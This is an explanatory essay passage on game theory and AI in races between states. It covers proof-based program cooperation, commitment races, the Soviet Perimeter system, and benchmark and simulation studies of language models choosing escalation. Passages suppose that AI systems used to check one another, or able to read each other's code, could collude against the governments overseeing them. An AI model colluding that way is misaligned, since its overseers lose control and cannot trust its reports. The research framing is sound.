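A program can also decide whether to cooperate by searching for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two of these programs meet, both find a proof and cooperate, provided they can search through long enough proofs. This happens even though the reasoning looks circular, since each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. No opponent can exploit them. Critch and colleagues didn't find this result obvious in advance, and they argue that even the outcomes of single games between such programs remain poorly understood. A government that handed decisions to a program like this could get an outcome it didn't expect.

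All these results require that each side can read the other's program, and that the program it reads is the one that runs. Suppose a player shows the copy program but secretly runs one that always defects, and the other side catches the switch with probability v and defects too. Honesty pays 3, so it is the better choice if

3 ≥ 4(1 − v) + 2v,

which means that v must be at least one half. If exploiting the other side pays 10 instead of 4, v must be at least seven-eighths. The threat of retaliation in a repeated game needed exactly the same values of d, the chance of another round, because the two conditions have the same form. Checking code can thus do in one round what retaliation does over many, even in a race whose loser could never retaliate. But a decisive advantage would also be worth far more. If cheating paid 102, inspectors would have to catch 99 switches out of 100.

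An AI model is much harder to understand than a few lines of code. A government could examine the billions of numbers that make up its rival's model and still not know what the model would do. The inspection would also give it a copy of the technology the two countries were racing to build.

Duclaux and colleagues study programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which family of models the other belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led simulated populations of programs to cooperate more. They see this partly as a danger, because developers often use one AI system to check another, and two systems that can read each other may collude instead. In an AI race, transparency between two governments' AI systems could help the systems uphold an agreement between the governments,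 but if the systems are disloyal, it could also help them collude against both governments.

Program equilibrium, which game theorists have studied since at least 2004, lets players in a prisoner's dilemma make their cooperation depend on reading each other's programs. People already use cruder versions of this. Companies can read each other's bylaws, as Critch and colleagues note, and some treaties take effect only once every party has ratified them. A state can still break a treaty later, which is the commitment problem Fearon described. A program that its owner could not secretly replace would solve that problem, but states would need a way to verify that the owner could not do so.

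### The rush to commit first

The ability to make binding commitments is dangerous when each side wants a different bargain. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. The strategist Thomas Schelling used this to explain nuclear brinkmanship, in which each side tries to show that it can't back down.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI systems might rush to make such commitments before thinking them through. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. These agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they will give in to a credible threat unless they worry about inviting more. The agent that commits first can therefore control what the other does. An agent counts as first if it commits before learning of the other's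 commitment, even if the other committed earlier.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. Suppose they have 20 units to divide and B has no use for more than 10. One standard definition, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of the two gains and gives each side 10. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 13.3 and B gets 6.7. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands total 23.3, which is 3.3 more than there is to divide. Each sees the other as demanding more than a fair share, and they go to war over the difference.

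Kokotajlo argues that systems clever enough to be dangerous might foresee this problem and still not avoid it. Both would be better off if both waited and learned more, but each gains by committing before the other, so they may commit while they still know too little. Harmful threats are fairly rare among people today, but people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might only need to change its code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 reply, first proposed that each system avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Its author then found a possibly fatal flaw, and now defends the solution mainly as a way to keep a small overlap in demands from escalating. That would be enough for the example above, but not for two systems whose demands were far apart.

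Schwartz and Horowitz tested part of Schelling's theory, which underlies the idea of a commitment race. They asked 800 people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. Some read that Vladimir Putin had threatened a nuclear response and would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would launch automatically. The second group put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11 percent of the first group. Two later experiments with milder wording, one on 117 members of Parliament, supported the theory less consistently. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are no reason to build such systems, but the results suggest why a government might be tempted to.

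In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built something close to a doomsday machine, called Perimeter. Once an official had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that these safeguards made Perimeter less automatic than the machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

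A commitment can deter only those who know about it, yet the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson described the system to the former CIA director James Woolsey, Woolsey said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's explanation that the Soviets built it partly to deter themselves. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow anyway could wait to see whether a warning was real. On this account, Perimeter reduced the pressure to fire early, as missile submarines do, whereas throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken is meant to pressure the other driver.

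Automation can also remove a human check. In September 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If an automatic system had a 1 percent chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of it doing so within 20 years would be about 18 percent. Schelling's theory allows for this risk, since brinkmanship works by making disaster more likely. AI would make each side's commitments faster and firmer, leaving less time to discover that they conflict.

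### Language models in classic games

AI systems could affect a race between states just by giving advice, even if they have no dangerous aims and make no commitments. *GT-HarmBench* tests how language models choose in situations such as military escalation and election manipulation. The benchmark started from 1,612 entries in a catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1, a language model, turned the entries that involved several parties into stories built on six simple games, and 1,535 scenarios remained after filtering. Each of 15 models then played both sides, with no communication between the sides. On average, the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 percent of the time.

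| Game | Average of 15 models | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98% | 59% | 2% |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 70% | 31% | 20% |
| Chicken | 77% | 92% | 91% | 54% |

Classical theory predicts more cooperation in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma. The order of the payoffs therefore predicts these two models' behavior poorly, though it predicts Grok's somewhat better.

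The models' choices also depend on how a scenario is presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced socially best choices by about 11 percentage points, averaged over the models tested with and without the numbers. When given only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and no story, the models defected about 91 percent of the time. A government that gave its AI adviser a table of payoffs might therefore get more aggressive advice than one that described the same situation in words.

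A trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each side was a much better remedy than binding contracts, raising the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points compared with 3. In Chicken, models that learned that the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and to 26 percent with messages. Schelling would expect a driver to respond this way to a rival who has promised to yield.

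The models probably did not treat the scenarios as tests. A check of ten models' reasoning found signs that they did in only 0.34 percent of samples on average, though a model may not write down everything that affects its choice. A bigger limitation is that each scenario was a single decision, so the models could not build a reputation or learn from what the other side did.

### Language models in nuclear crises

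In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in longer games. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced their own move and then chose their actual one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

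In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a GPT-5.2 attack or threat. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

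GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. If deadlines had no effect, a split this lopsided in either direction would still occur about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of time. Still, game theory predicts the same pattern when both sides know which round is the last. If a government's AI adviser behaves this way, relying on it would be especially unwise when a race seems about to produce a permanent winner.

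Escalation also depended on which models were playing. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening all-out nuclear attack within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, although one of them was slowly losing territory. Payne concludes that a theory based only on the two sides' military power would miss this difference.

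We can't use these games to estimate how likely a real nuclear war is. The prompts gave the leaders personalities, and some included a warning that a model's opportunity might not come again. Every game produced a winner. The models had nothing to lose, and they didn't have to persuade a cabinet or give orders to officers who might refuse. Payne says that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. Payne also cites some evidence that models are more aggressive than people, from a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But Payne's own tournament had no human players for comparison.

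Simulations are better at showing how unstable a model's behavior can be. Claude 4.5 Opus was the most cooperative model in *GT-HarmBench*, while Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games in Payne's tournament. Part of the gap may come from training, since these are different versions, but the tasks also differed greatly. A developer who tested a model only on short dilemmas would learn little about how it might act in a long crisis with a deadline. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

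An AI adviser need not be a new player in the game, because the government still decides. Jervis wrote about leaders who misread their rivals, and GPT-5.2's tendency to predict too much restraint from its opponents fits that work well. The adviser is harder to represent in a payoff table, where each player must rank the outcomes in a fixed order, because several of these models changed their choices when the same payoffs appeared as numbers instead of only in a story. If two governments relied on such advice, each would have to guess how the other had worded its question.
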